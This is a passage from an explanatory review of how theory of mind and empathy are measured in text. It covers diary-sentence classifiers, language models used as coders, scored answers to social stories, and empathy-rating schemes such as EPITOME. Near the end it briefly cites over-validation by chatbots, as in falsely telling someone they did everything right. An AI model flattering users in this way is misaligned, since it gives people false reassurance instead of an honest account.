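The fall doesn't show how the second BERT would perform on the full dataset, because half of the test consists of levels that are rare there. If the test matched the dataset's proportions and errors were again spread evenly, about 40% of the model's level 3 labels would be right, rather than 32%. It would miss more true level 3 sentences but raise fewer false alarms, which is probably better for someone who plans to read the flagged sentences as examples of perspective-taking.

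### What the classifiers may have learned

Annotators marked only the sentences about other people. If a diary had none, all its sentences counted as level 0. In diaries that did have some, the self-focused sentences apparently got no label and were left out of the dataset, although one figure caption implies otherwise. If so, "I made soup" would be level 0 in a diary about a day alone but left out if the next sentence was about the writer's mother.

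A classifier could therefore do well at level 0 partly by recognizing the kind of diary a sentence came from, since people presumably write about different things on days when they mention nobody else. Nobody tested the classifiers on self-focused sentences from diaries that do mention others, though such sentences would be common in real use.

The missing sentences might also explain a contradiction. The researchers conclude that self-focused sentences vastly outnumbered the rest, but in their counts level 0 makes up 32% of the dataset and level 1 59%. They may have been describing the complete diaries, or they may have made a mistake. If the complete diaries contained as many unlabelled sentences as labelled ones, level 3 would make up only 2% of the total, and BERT's precision at level 3 would drop to about 23% even if it handled the extra sentences as well as the level 0 sentences it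 was tested on.

A classifier could also use the writer's style as a shortcut. Nearly 4,000 people wrote between four and five diaries each on average. The researchers report balancing the sentences by level and length, but they don't report keeping each writer's sentences together when dividing them into training and test sets. If someone habitually writes "my poor mother must be exhausted", a classifier could learn the habit from one diary and use it to classify sentences in another. Its test scores would then overstate how well it classifies sentences by new writers.

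The most serious limit is that level 3 is for writers who "successfully" take another's perspective, but nobody asked the other people what they had thought or felt. The sentence "It must have been hard for them to continue working" would be level 3 even if the workers had been relieved to keep their jobs. The label shows that an annotator found the attempt convincing. Checking whether the writer was right requires a measure with a known answer, such as the other person's own report.

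In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025), two people with access to video of dialogues traced the speakers' mental states utterance by utterance. Their traces were the standard for judging language models and two other people, all of whom had only the words. Including people with the same limited information as the models is useful, because an inference that these people also miss may not be recoverable from the text. But the standard is still what well-informed observers inferred, since the speakers didn't say what they believed.

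ToM-Diary allowed a weaker check. Contributors answered questions about their own empathy, loneliness and stress, so the researchers could have tested whether those who described themselves as more empathic wrote more level 3 sentences, but they don't report doing so.

### Language models as annotators

A researcher starting now would probably give a language model the coding rules instead of training a classifier on thousands of labeled examples. None of the studies below applies ToM-Diary's levels, but together they test most of what such a project would need.

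*Validating the use of large language models for psychological text classification* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find reported speech in similar material, 1,500 paragraphs from ten online diaries that were each kept for more than ten years. The researchers developed their prompts on a third of the paragraphs and tested the final versions on the rest. The best prompt had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.77.

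They give this prompt an F1 of 0.91, but that is a weighted average that includes the many paragraphs without reported speech. The F1 for reported speech alone is 0.81. Reported speech occurred in 24% of the paragraphs. If it occurred in only 4.1%, the same error rates would give a precision of about 43%, so replacing BERT with a language model doesn't solve the problem of rare categories.

One borderline case in the study was a sentence like "my friend thinks the concert is going to be sold out", which could report the friend's words or summarize the friend's thoughts. ToM-Diary's annotators had the same trouble with "they think". A better model can't resolve this ambiguity if the writer doesn't explain how they know what the other person thinks.

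GPT-4o did much worse when the category required more inference. When it graded the harm caused by poor care in letters of complaint to hospitals, it matched the human coders only about a third of the time. It often seemed to base the grade on how ill the patient was rather than on what the staff had done. Classifying perspective-taking probably requires more inference than the first task and less than the second. The attribution is usually explicit in the sentence, as reported speech is, but deciding whether it is a fair reading or a hasty conclusion takes judgement about the situation.

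The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the definition behind it. In another task in the same study, the researchers replaced the technical term "other-initiations of repair" with "clarification requests", and F1 rose from 0.61 to 0.77. Likewise, asking "Does the writer say or imply what someone else thinks, wants or feels?" may work better than asking "Does the writer mentalize?"

Longer instructions didn't consistently help GPT-4o, but they made a large difference in *From Llama to language* (2025). Two clinical psychologists wrote detailed prompts for a system that rates personal narratives from 1 to 7 on eight scales. One scale measures how complex the narrator's picture of people is, and another measures how well the narrator understands why people act as they do. ChatGPT-4 and Claude 2 then rated 58 narratives that experts had already scored.

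The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which works for numerical ratings and equals 1 when they match exactly. With the detailed prompts, the average of the two models' ratings reached 0.77 for the overall score, compared with 0.56 for a short description of the scale and 0.48 for a one-line request. Even the one-line request reached 0.87 for the emotional tone of a narrative, but both simple prompts stayed below 0.50 for understanding why people act.

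That pattern suggests a risk in scoring perspective-taking with a vague prompt, because the model may instead rate whether a passage sounds warm or unhappy, which it does well. The results may somewhat overstate the advantage of the detailed prompts, since ten of the 58 narratives on each scale came from the manual that the psychologists had used to write and refine those prompts.

Pimentel and Meyer (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Coders in Psychological Assessment*, described a fuller procedure and tested it on a category nearly as rare as level 3. People taking the Rorschach test say what they see in inkblots, and coders mark "morbid" answers, such as a sad dog or a butterfly with a broken wing. The researchers refined their prompt on 60 answers, half of them morbid, then used it unchanged on 2,176 answers from 84 other people. About 9% of these 2,176 answers were morbid.

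On the balanced answers, GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.92. For the main test, the researchers chose the cheaper GPT-4.1 Mini, which had performed similarly. In three runs of the main test, its precision ranged from 0.69 to 0.73, and its recall was about 0.80. Its kappa with the human coders ranged from 0.72 to 0.74, below the 0.81 an earlier study found for students.

Totals for each person were much better, with an intraclass correlation of 0.94 to 0.95, because misses and false alarms partly cancelled out. The same could happen with perspective-taking if each writer has written enough sentences, but not if the errors for certain writers are mostly misses or mostly false alarms, as they would be for someone who constantly mentions other people.

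The most recent of these studies combines a language model with a successor to BERT. Yan and colleagues had two trained coders label 30 messages in each of four categories. One category, close to perspective-taking, was the assistant reading the user's mind, as in "It sounds like you have a great plan already". The coders' agreement on that category was 0.93 by Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa.

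GPT-6.1 Terra then applied the same codebook. Where both coders agreed, its labels matched theirs 95% of the time. To label the full collection of conversations, the researchers trained a smaller model, ModernBERT, on GPT-6.1 Terra's labels. They split the data by scenario, so the test conversations came from situations ModernBERT hadn't seen in training. This prevents the kind of leak that ToM-Diary may have had.

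ModernBERT reproduced GPT-6.1 Terra's labels well, but its kappa was lower for detecting when the assistant inferred the user's mental states (0.75 to 0.80) than for detecting when it presented itself as having a mind (0.88 to 0.90). As with ToM-Diary, inferences about someone else were harder to classify. The human check was also small. Coders agreed on only six positive messages in the study's most important category, users treating the assistant as having a mind, and ModernBERT found four of them.

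### How to do it now

These studies, and the problems with ToM-Diary, suggest the following procedure:

1. **Replace the levels with separate questions.** Ask whether the sentence mentions another person, whether it attributes a thought, desire or feeling to them, whether the writer inferred this or was told, and whether the writer offers a reason for it. Record criticism and sympathy separately, so that an unkind but perceptive sentence isn't counted as a failure.
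2. **Draw a random sample from the text you want to measure.** Label every sentence in it, including self-focused sentences next to ones about other people. Extra examples of rare categories are useful for developing the prompt but shouldn't be in the final test.
3. **Have two people label the sample independently.** Let them see the surrounding text, and calculate kappa for each question before they discuss their disagreements.
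4. **Divide the sample by writer.** Use about a third of the writers to develop the prompt and keep the others for the test.
5. **Write the prompt from the coding rules and read its errors.** Give the model the same surrounding text that the coders had. Try a short version as well as a detailed one, and then stop changing the prompt. Revise the rules only if an error exposes a real gap in them, because coding rules that drift towards the model's answers will make agreement look better than it is.
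6. **Run the final prompt on the test writers several times.** Report precision and recall for each category, and how often the model agrees with itself.
7. **Train a smaller classifier only if cost requires it.** Check it against human labels, because agreement with the language model could mean that it has copied the model's mistakes.

The second step requires the most labelling. At a base rate of 4.1%, a test set of 1,000 sentences contains about 41 true cases. If the model finds 72% of them, the margin of error on its recall is about ±14 percentage points. Reducing that margin to ±5 points takes about 310 true cases, or about 7,500 labelled sentences.

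Once the error rates are known, a researcher can correct the overall share of flagged sentences:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of other sentences that the model wrongly flags. In the ToM-Diary calculation it is 6.6%, so a flagged share of 9.2% becomes (9.2 − 6.6) / (72 − 6.6), or about 4%. The correction works for a group of writers only if the model's error rates for that group match those in the test. Before comparing two groups, such as diarists who live alone and diarists with large families, a researcher should measure the false-alarm rate in each.

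## Scoring written answers against a known mental state

Nobody could check whether ToM-Diary's level 3 sentences were right, because the people in the diaries never said what they had thought. Psychologists can avoid this problem by choosing a story about a character whose mental state they treat as known, and giving it to every participant. Each participant explains in writing what the character thinks or feels, and a coder scores the explanation with a rubric that lists which answers earn points.

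Since everyone answers the same question, differences in topic can't explain differences in scores, as they can with diaries and letters. But the question also tells participants to think about someone's mind, so their scores show what they can infer when asked, not how often they do so unprompted.

### Automating the scoring of children's answers

Two tests for older children work this way. In the Strange Stories, children explain why characters lie, bluff or misunderstand each other, and in the Silent Film task, they explain scenes from a silent comedy. *Mindreading is an Asynchronous Joint Activity* (Apperly, Devine and Butterfill, 2025) describes a scene in which a man called Harold sits in the back of a van to fill in a form. The driver doesn't notice him, locks the door and drives away.

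When asked why the driver locked Harold in, a child scores 2 points for explaining that the driver didn't know Harold was there. Saying that the driver wanted to get on with his rounds is a partial explanation and scores 1. Saying that the driver wanted to kidnap Harold scores 0, although "wanted" would raise the child's score in a count of mental-state words.

Kovatchev, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *What is on your mind?*, collected 11,311 answers to the two tests from children aged 7 to 14. They called the dataset MIND-CA and trained several programs to score the answers. The best, DistilBERT (a compact version of BERT), gave the same score as the human coders 91% of the time. Always giving the most common score would have matched the coders 35% of the time.

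The model had to learn some very fine distinctions. When asked why some men hid, one child wrote that they didn't want the woman to find them and got 2 points. Another wrote that they didn't want the woman to see them and got 1.

Kovatchev and colleagues also examined 220 of DistilBERT's errors. In 46% of them, the answer was unusual, and in 28%, it resembled answers that deserved a different score. This suggests DistilBERT relied on familiar phrasing, but the researchers didn't report how common such answers were among those it scored correctly.

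In *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Systems for Automated Measurement*, Devine, Kovatchev and colleagues (2023) trained DistilBERT on answers from 1,135 children and tested it on a new sample of 1,020. Its agreement with human coders averaged 0.86 by Krippendorff's alpha. Teachers tended to rate children with higher scores as more socially competent, after the researchers accounted for age, verbal ability and other characteristics. The association was about as strong for automated scores (0.30) as for human ones (0.28). This is better evidence of construct validity than agreement alone, because it connects the answers to how children get on with others.

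The researchers also tried giving credit for any reference to a character's mental state, whether or not it suited the story. Those scores didn't fit a single underlying ability well, whereas the original scores did. This is further evidence against using the amount of mental-state talk to measure theory of mind.

### Ten stories and their authors' answers

Teenagers and adults need harder questions. *Automatic Scoring of an Open-Response Measure of Advanced Mind-Reading* (Wang, Dsouza and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on ten real stories that a diverse group of 17- and 18-year-olds wrote about their social lives. The right answers come from the teenagers' own interpretations of their stories, whereas in most tests of this kind, researchers choose the right answers themselves or use the majority view. The University of Birmingham team gave the test to 1,733 people aged 13 to 30.

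In one story, a young woman with sensory needs visits a Halloween attraction at a theme park. It is so loud that she has to keep her fingers in her ears, which makes her self-conscious. An actor playing a ferryman notices, hobbles off, and comes back to press a small packet of earplugs into her hand. She gives him a thumbs up, and he goes back to warning the visitors about their journey in his raspy voice. The question is why she appreciated that he stayed in character.

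The answers below are illustrations, scored by the published part of the rubric:

| Answer | Score | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "He helped her without making a scene, so she didn't feel embarrassed." | 1 | It recognizes that she didn't want attention drawn to her needs |
| "It didn't spoil the immersion for her or anyone else." | 0 (incomplete) | It considers people's experience but misses her self-consciousness |
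| "It kept it fun." | 0 (no mental state inferred) | It comments on the situation without saying what it meant to her |

The last two answers both score zero, although only the last ignores the woman's point of view altogether. The test therefore records whether participants reached the author's interpretation, but not whether they tried to interpret the woman's mental state. A researcher interested in people who rarely consider other minds should record these two types of answer separately.

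The test was hard enough to reveal differences among adults. The share of participants who passed ranged from 16.1% on the fifth story to 58.3% on the second, and averaged 41%.

Letting authors set the answers partly addresses the double empathy problem, because someone with sensory needs decides what she felt, rather than a coder who may never have had such needs. This method works best for questions about the author's own mind. If the question had been why the ferryman raised an eyebrow at her, the woman could only have given her own inference about what he meant. Even her account of her own feelings relies on memory, whereas studies of empathic accuracy usually ask people soon after the event.

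### Training people and models to score

Four coders each needed at least 14 hours of training to reach a kappa above 0.7 with a lead coder. The coders then scored different portions of the data, taking about 33 seconds per answer, and periodically rescored some of each other's work. At that pace, scoring every answer once takes about 158 hours.

The language models received the story, the question, the rubric and a participant's answer, and returned 1 or 0. Wang and colleagues tried several versions of the prompt on GPT-4o. Putting XML tags, which are text labels, around each part of the prompt raised accuracy from 82% to 84%. In a separate comparison, the full rubric gave 88% accuracy, a summary 86% and a paraphrase 85%, although human coders found the full version difficult to apply consistently. Adding ten scored answers per story hardly changed GPT-4o's accuracy, and adding 50 lowered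 it by about a point.

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the task, helped much more. The researchers used 80% of the answers for training, 10% for adjusting the settings and 10% for testing. They could give the two GPT models only 50 answers per story. For some of the other models, they also doubled the training data by having GPT-4o paraphrase every answer.

| Grader | Prompt only | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with paraphrases |
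| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 89.4% | 92.8% | not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.7% | 90.5% | not reported |
| Phi-4 | 81.5% | 87.5% | 87.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.1% | 88.7% | 91.6% |
| Phi-3.5 | 73.5% | 83.8% | 90.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.3% | 91.1% | 90.5% |
| Longformer | 50.0% | 86.7% | 91.6% |
| RoBERTa-large (sees only the answer) | not applicable | 92.0% | not reported |
| BERT-base (sees only the answer) | not applicable | 90.2% | not reported |

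Fine-tuned GPT-4o also reached a kappa of 0.83. At 92.8% accuracy, it would score about seven answers wrongly for every ten people who took the test. These errors may matter little when comparing large groups, provided they don't favour one group. They matter more when screening individuals for autism, because the average participant earned only about four points out of ten. Wang and colleagues suggest this use but didn't test it.

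All these models are now old. A current one might do as well without fine-tuning, but a researcher would still need human scores to check it against.

### Whether the model outperformed trained coders

During the project, spot checks revealed that two of the four coders had drifted from the rubric on certain stories. The researchers had fine-tuned GPT-4o rescore those answers, and the lead coder decided every case in which it disagreed with the original coder. They then calculated how well each agreed with the lead coder:

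| Coder | Story | Coder's kappa | GPT-4o's kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| A | 5 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| A | 6 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| B | 1 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| B | 2 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| B | 3 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| B | 5 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| B | 8 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| B | 10 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

GPT-4o did better in six of the nine comparisons. Wang and colleagues write that it did better on every story except the fifth, but coder B also beat it on the third. More importantly, the comparisons include only the two coders who had already drifted, so they don't show that GPT-4o outperforms trained coders in general.

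The kappas are also hard to interpret. The researchers say they calculated them only for answers on which GPT-4o and the coder disagreed, but that can't be literally true. With only two possible scores, the lead coder would have agreed with exactly one of them each time, so GPT-4o and the coder couldn't both have reached kappas above 0.9, as they did on the first story. Presumably the researchers also included the answers on which the two agreed and counted those as correct. If so, they missed any mistake that both had made, and both kappas are too high.

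Agreement with a lead coder also differs from agreement between independent people. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a paper on how language models behave when users push them, having one person settle disagreements raised agreement among human coders from 0.46 to 0.79. According to the paper, the higher figure largely measures that person's consistency. Fine-tuned GPT-4o may similarly have learned the lead coder's habits, including any mistaken ones.

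The result may not apply to other kinds of coding. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025), seven language models coded transcripts of people reasoning aloud, and all of them agreed with human coders less than the humans agreed with each other. A fairer test of the Birmingham graders would compare the model's scores on a random sample of answers with those of two experienced coders, and the coders' scores with each other. The coders would work independently, without seeing the model's scores.

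### Accuracy on hard questions

On the fifth story, few people passed, so a program that gave everyone 0 would be right 83.9% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, Phi-3.5 and Mistral-7B all did worse than that with a prompt alone. Always giving the more common score on each story would average 64% across the test, about the same as Llama's 64.3% before fine-tuning.

Kappa corrects for this. With a prompt alone, GPT-4o was about as accurate on the fifth story (87.3%) as on the second (86.7%). Suppose that on each story it gave a point as often as the human coders did:

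second story: chance agreement = 0.583² + 0.417² = 0.514, so kappa = (0.867 − 0.514) / (1 − 0.514), or about 0.73

fifth story: chance agreement = 0.161² + 0.839² = 0.730, so kappa = (0.873 − 0.730) / (1 − 0.730), or about 0.53

Two graders with nearly equal accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how well they distinguish good answers from bad ones. For a hard question, researchers should also report precision and recall for the correct answers.

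### Verbal skill

Someone may understand the woman well but score 0 because they write only "he was nice about it". Others may earn the point because they express themselves more fully, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better inference.

In *Mindreading quality versus quantity*, Pomareda, Devine and Apperly (2024) had 128 psychology students explain film clips. They scored how well each explanation fitted the events separately from how many mental-state terms it contained. Verbal ability correlated at 0.21 with explanation quality and accounted for about 4% of its variation. The real correlation could be stronger, because the verbal test was unreliable in this sample and psychology students probably vary less in verbal ability than the general population.

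Devine and colleagues found that answer length didn't account for the underlying ability their test measured in children. Wang and colleagues don't report a comparable check for the Birmingham stories.

One remedy is to include questions that require a written explanation but no mental-state inference. *Theory of Mind impairment in childhood narcolepsy type 1* used five of the Strange Stories and three control stories in which the child has to work out the physical cause of a character's behaviour. A child who explains the control stories well but does badly on the other five probably isn't just struggling to put an explanation into words.

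### More than one reasonable interpretation

The author's interpretation is not always the only reasonable one. The woman calls the attraction "really fun" and ends her story by marvelling that the ferryman hardly broke character. A reader could reasonably conclude that she enjoyed the illusion and was glad it continued. This may even be true, but the answer gets no credit because it isn't the reason she gave.

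Other answers could fit more than one of the rubric's categories. "She was relieved that she hadn't spoiled it for her sister" could earn the point, because the rubric accepts answers saying that the ferryman didn't make her feel like a nuisance. It could also earn 0, because the rubric rejects answers about preserving the immersion for others.

Apperly and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the Birmingham test, argue that a good interpretation is roughly what a relevant group of people would agree on after discussing it, so different groups may accept different answers. Apperly and colleagues describe research by Yeung in which younger and older adults tended to interpret the same picture differently. If young adults had set the right answer, some older people would have lost points because of their age rather than a lack of ability.

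A similar effect may influence scores on the Birmingham stories. *A new measure of social understanding in adolescents and adults* describes what appears to be the same test and reports that similarity between participants and story authors influenced scores. If similarity helped, as seems likely, people with sensory needs of their own might find the earplug story easier. A high score on one story could then reflect shared experience, and only high scores on stories by many different authors would suggest a general ability.

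A popular answer isn't necessarily right about the author's mental state. Someone measuring empathic accuracy should keep the author's report as the standard, but could show the author the most common answers marked wrong and ask whether any were also true. Someone studying how people normally interpret one another might credit any answer that a suitable panel accepts.

### The difference between grading an inference and making one

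The rubric for the earplug story accepts many phrasings, including that the ferryman didn't make the woman feel embarrassed, awkward or self-conscious. A grader could learn to reward these words without checking what the answer means. It might then accept "She was embarrassed that he stayed in character", which gets her feelings backwards, and reject "It looked like part of the show, so nobody stared", which deserves the point but uses none of the words. Researchers should write some answers of both kinds to test the grader.

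The BERT and RoBERTa classifiers show how accurately answers can be graded from their wording alone. Wang and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each story and gave it only the participants' answers, without the story, question or rubric. RoBERTa-large still reached 92.0% accuracy, less than one percentage point below GPT-4o. It had learned which answers to each story usually earned a point, but it couldn't have inferred why the woman appreciated the ferryman's behaviour, because it had no information about her beyond what participants happened to write.

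GPT-4o had both the story and the rubric, which contains the right answer, so it only had to judge whether a participant's words meant the same thing. That requires understanding language and sometimes careful judgement, but it doesn't necessarily require inferring anything about the woman. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their study whether language models grade well because they can infer mental states or because they follow the coding manual accurately.

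A model's accuracy as a grader therefore doesn't measure the model's own theory of mind. A model that infers mental states well might still grade poorly because it is bad at applying a complicated rubric. The researchers compared three versions of the rubric but never tried removing it. Without a rubric, a model would have to decide what the woman felt before it could score an answer. A more direct test would be to have the model answer the question itself, as language models have done with the Strange Stories, and have people score its answer without knowing who wrote it.

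## Rating the empathy expressed in a reply

The Birmingham coders could mark an explanation wrong because the story's author had supplied the right answer. There is no such answer for a reply to someone in distress, and several quite different replies may be good. Researchers therefore ask raters either to give an overall impression of the reply or to look for particular things that a supportive reply might do.

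### The EPITOME scheme

EPITOME is a widely used scheme of the more specific kind. Sharma, Miner and colleagues adapted it from scales for face-to-face therapy to suit short exchanges on support forums (*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, 2020). The rater reads the original post and the response, then scores three components as 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong). The examples below are all responses to the post "I am about to have an anxiety attack".

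| Component | What the response does | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional reactions | Expresses warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | Communicates an understanding of the person's feelings or experiences | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | Asks about feelings or experiences the person hasn't stated | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

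A response that only gives advice or information scores 0 on all three.

Sharma and colleagues class interpretations and explorations as the cognitive side of empathy, but the amount of mental-state inference they require depends on their level. "I understand how you feel" gets a point without showing that the writer has understood anything, and "What happened?" requires no inference. A strong interpretation attributes a feeling to the person, though often one that almost anybody in that situation would have. A strong exploration may require the most inference, because the writer has to think of a feeling that the person might have but hasn't mentioned. An emotional reaction only requires noticing that something is wrong.

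Here is how the scheme would probably score the two replies to the woman whose father rang about his drill:

| Component | "Ouch, that must have hurt. I'm so sorry." | "So when you saw his name come up, you thought he'd remembered." |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional reactions | 2 | 0 |
| Interpretations | 2 | 2 |
| Explorations | 0 | 0 |

If the component scores are added into an overall score, the condolence gets twice as many points as the guess. The two replies score the same even on interpretations, although only the guess names the belief behind the hurt. The scores also wouldn't change if the message came from the woman who gave up on birthday calls years ago, because the rater judges whether the reply communicates an understanding, not whether that understanding is correct.

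Sharma and colleagues measure expressed rather than perceived empathy, partly because asking people in distress to rate the replies they get is difficult and ethically risky.

Eight crowdworkers, trained through phone calls and practice posts, labelled 10,143 pairs of posts and responses. Their agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.69. They judged 26% of the responses to contain a strong interpretation and 3% a weak one, so in practice the interpretation component is close to a yes-or-no judgment of whether the response names a feeling or experience.

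A classifier trained on these labels was right about 80% of the time. When Sharma and colleagues applied it to 235,000 exchanges, they found that empathy was associated with positive feedback from the people seeking help, which is some evidence that the labels capture something those people value. But the classifier might not need the original message to score a response. Lahnala and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that models scoring empathy tend to ignore it. Such a model could learn that responses containing "that must be" usually score high, and give a high score to one that makes no sense in context.

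### How far raters agree

Agreement among people who trained together may partly reflect shared habits. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared raters who had not practised together until they agreed. They took 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support, 50 from each of four datasets, and used the rating framework that belonged to each:

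- **Empathetic Dialogues** asks three questions, about empathy, relevance and fluency.
- **EPITOME** asks about the three components above.
- **Perceived Empathy** asks nine questions, such as how far the response would make the person feel understood, validated or cared for.
- **Lend an Ear** asks about three things to do (validate emotions, encourage the person to say more, demonstrate understanding) and three to avoid (unsolicited advice, turning the focus to oneself, dismissing emotions).

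These frameworks reward different replies. EPITOME treats "I also have anxiety attacks at times" as part of a strong interpretation, but a Lend an Ear rater might mark the writer down for talking about themselves. Practical advice counts as support under Perceived Empathy but earns no credit under EPITOME. Lend an Ear counts it as a fault if the person didn't ask for it.

Three communication experts and three language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) rated every conversation. The crowd ratings came mostly from the original datasets. Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, in which a disagreement of two points counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. The table shows the median kappa for the three pairs of experts, then how well Gemini and the crowd each agreed with the experts' median rating.

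| Component | Experts with each other | Model with experts | Crowd with experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Emotional reactions (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrating understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
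| Validating emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Fluency (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Median of all 21 components | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. Apart from fluency, they agreed least about whether a response showed understanding or validated feelings. This is a problem for using such ratings to study theory of mind, because interpretations and demonstrating understanding are the components closest to it. More training might improve agreement, since the experts received only a brief overview of the frameworks. Kumar and colleagues regard the experts' agreement as a lower bound.

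Kumar and colleagues conclude that models come close to expert reliability. In the table, the models look slightly better than that, but the comparison favours them. Each expert was compared with another individual expert, whereas Gemini was compared with the median of all three, which is steadier than any one person's rating. That could explain how Gemini reached 0.59 on interpretations when the experts typically reached only 0.29 with each other. A fairer test would take each expert in turn and compare both that expert and Gemini with the other two. The prompt also contained three example conversations with expert scores, and the three experts co-wrote the paper.

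Gemini clearly failed at rating whether a reply dismisses emotions, where its agreement with the experts was only 0.17. Someone screening a chatbot's replies for harm would particularly want to catch such replies. All three models are now old and a current one may do better on this component, but a good average across components wouldn't show that it does.

Crowdworkers were more generous than the experts on 18 of the 21 components. In the EPITOME conversations, they found strong interpretations half the time, compared with a fifth of the time for the experts. One responder asked, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" The experts rated this a weak exploration, partly because it left supporting the person to others, while the crowdworker gave it the maximum score.

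But experts aren't necessarily better at predicting how a recipient feels. In the Perceived Empathy dataset, the people who had shared their problems also rated the replies they received. On the six questions where crowdworkers agreed with these recipients more than experts did, the median weighted kappa was 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts. Kumar and colleagues suspect that recipients and crowdworkers both rate generously out of politeness. This is plausible, since weighted kappa is higher for groups that use the same part of the scale. A correlation, which ignores differences in overall generosity, would help to show whether the two groups also preferred the same replies.

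None of the 21 components penalizes a reply for agreeing too readily. In Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026), Matthew Groh, one of Kumar's co-authors, gives "You did everything right, this had nothing to do with you" as an example of over-validation. This reply is false if the person was partly to blame, but a rater who sees only that person's account could still score it highly for validating emotions.

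### Well-liked replies that follow a template

Raters generally prefer replies written by language models. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, collected replies to 101 Reddit posts from three models and from 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field. A separate group of people rated the replies for empathy from 1 to 5 without knowing who wrote each one. The models' replies averaged between 4.14 and 4.20, and the human writers' replies averaged 3.71. Length doesn't explain the gap, because two of the models wrote much shorter replies than the people did.

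To see what the replies had in common, the researchers divided each one into phrases and labelled them with ten tactics: emotional expression, empowerment, validation, information, paraphrasing, reappraisal, self-disclosure, advice, offers of assistance and questions. They then looked for sequences that recurred. The template they found runs as follows:

1. The reply may open with an emotional expression, such as "I'm so sorry".
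2. It paraphrases what the person said, validates their feelings, or alternates between the two.
3. It may add another emotional expression or an encouraging remark about the person.
4. It gives advice or information, or paraphrases again.
5. It offers more validation, emotional expression, encouragement or reappraisal (a different way of looking at the situation), then returns to step 4. This can happen twice.

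Shorter replies count as fitting if they stop partway through but contain nothing else. A reply to the message about the drill might look like this:

| Text | Tactic | Step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I'm so sorry." | Emotional expression | 1 |
| "It sounds like he rang on your birthday but only asked about the drill." | Paraphrasing | 2 |
| "It's completely understandable to feel hurt." | Validation | 2 |
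| "You could tell him how the call made you feel." | Advice | 4 |
| "He may just have lost track of the date." | Reappraisal | 5 |
| "It might also help to plan something nice with a friend." | Advice | 4, again |

The template fitted 83% to 90% of the models' replies and 40% of the human ones. Gueorguieva and colleagues then tested it on replies to 1,000 new posts from newer versions of the same models, using another language model to label the tactics. It fitted 60% to 83% of these replies, but only 6% of the most upvoted Reddit comments of at least 100 words on the same posts, taking one comment per post.

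The template is fairly loose, since it allows seven of the ten tactics in many combinations and leaves out only self-disclosure, questions and offers of assistance. In the Reddit comments, 68% of writers disclosed something about themselves, while no model did so in the first experiment. The low figure for Reddit therefore partly reflects how often people talk about their own lives. The comparison is also between many replies from each model and a few replies from each of many people. A single person might have a template too, although that wouldn't explain why models from three different companies share one.

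A reply written from a template can score well without reflecting how the particular person feels, because most of the template's steps need only the words of the message. The reply above would probably earn full marks on EPITOME for emotional reactions and interpretations. Its paraphrase repeats the facts, and "understandable to feel hurt" suits most people who get such a call. If the annoyed woman had sent the message, the reply would be wrong about her feelings but would get the same score. Raters who read only a few replies by different writers also can't notice the template being reused, but someone who confides in the same chatbot every week probably will.

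A reply can fit the template and still be thoughtful, however. Gueorguieva and colleagues stress that the models refer to what each person wrote. Their definition of paraphrasing includes inferred feelings and experiences, so "you thought he'd remembered" could count as a paraphrase, just as a bare repetition of the facts would. Labelling the tactics can't distinguish a perceptive paraphrase from an empty one. Doing so requires testing whether the reply fits this message better than it fits similar ones.

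### Whether good support is formulaic

There is a case for formulaic replies. Mourners don't usually object that "I'm sorry for your loss" is unoriginal, and a friend who tried to be original might hurt them. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* describes empathic communication as an idiom, a set of conventional moves that people learn and recipients recognize as care. On this view, language models score well because they are fluent in the idiom, and their high scores are not suspicious.

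Two of the figures above fit this view. Writers with a psychology background followed the template far more often than the Redditors did, perhaps because their courses teach paraphrasing and validation. Gueorguieva and colleagues admit that some of these writers may have used AI. Recipients may need to know that someone is on their side before they care how well that person has understood them.

Acknowledging and mirroring feelings more explicitly doesn't reliably improve a reply. *What Makes an LLM Response Read as Empathic?* describes training models to do this, which raised their scores on automatic measures of empathy, but human raters didn't reliably prefer the new replies. People may expect some acknowledgment and mirroring, so that leaving them out makes a reply worse but adding more helps little.

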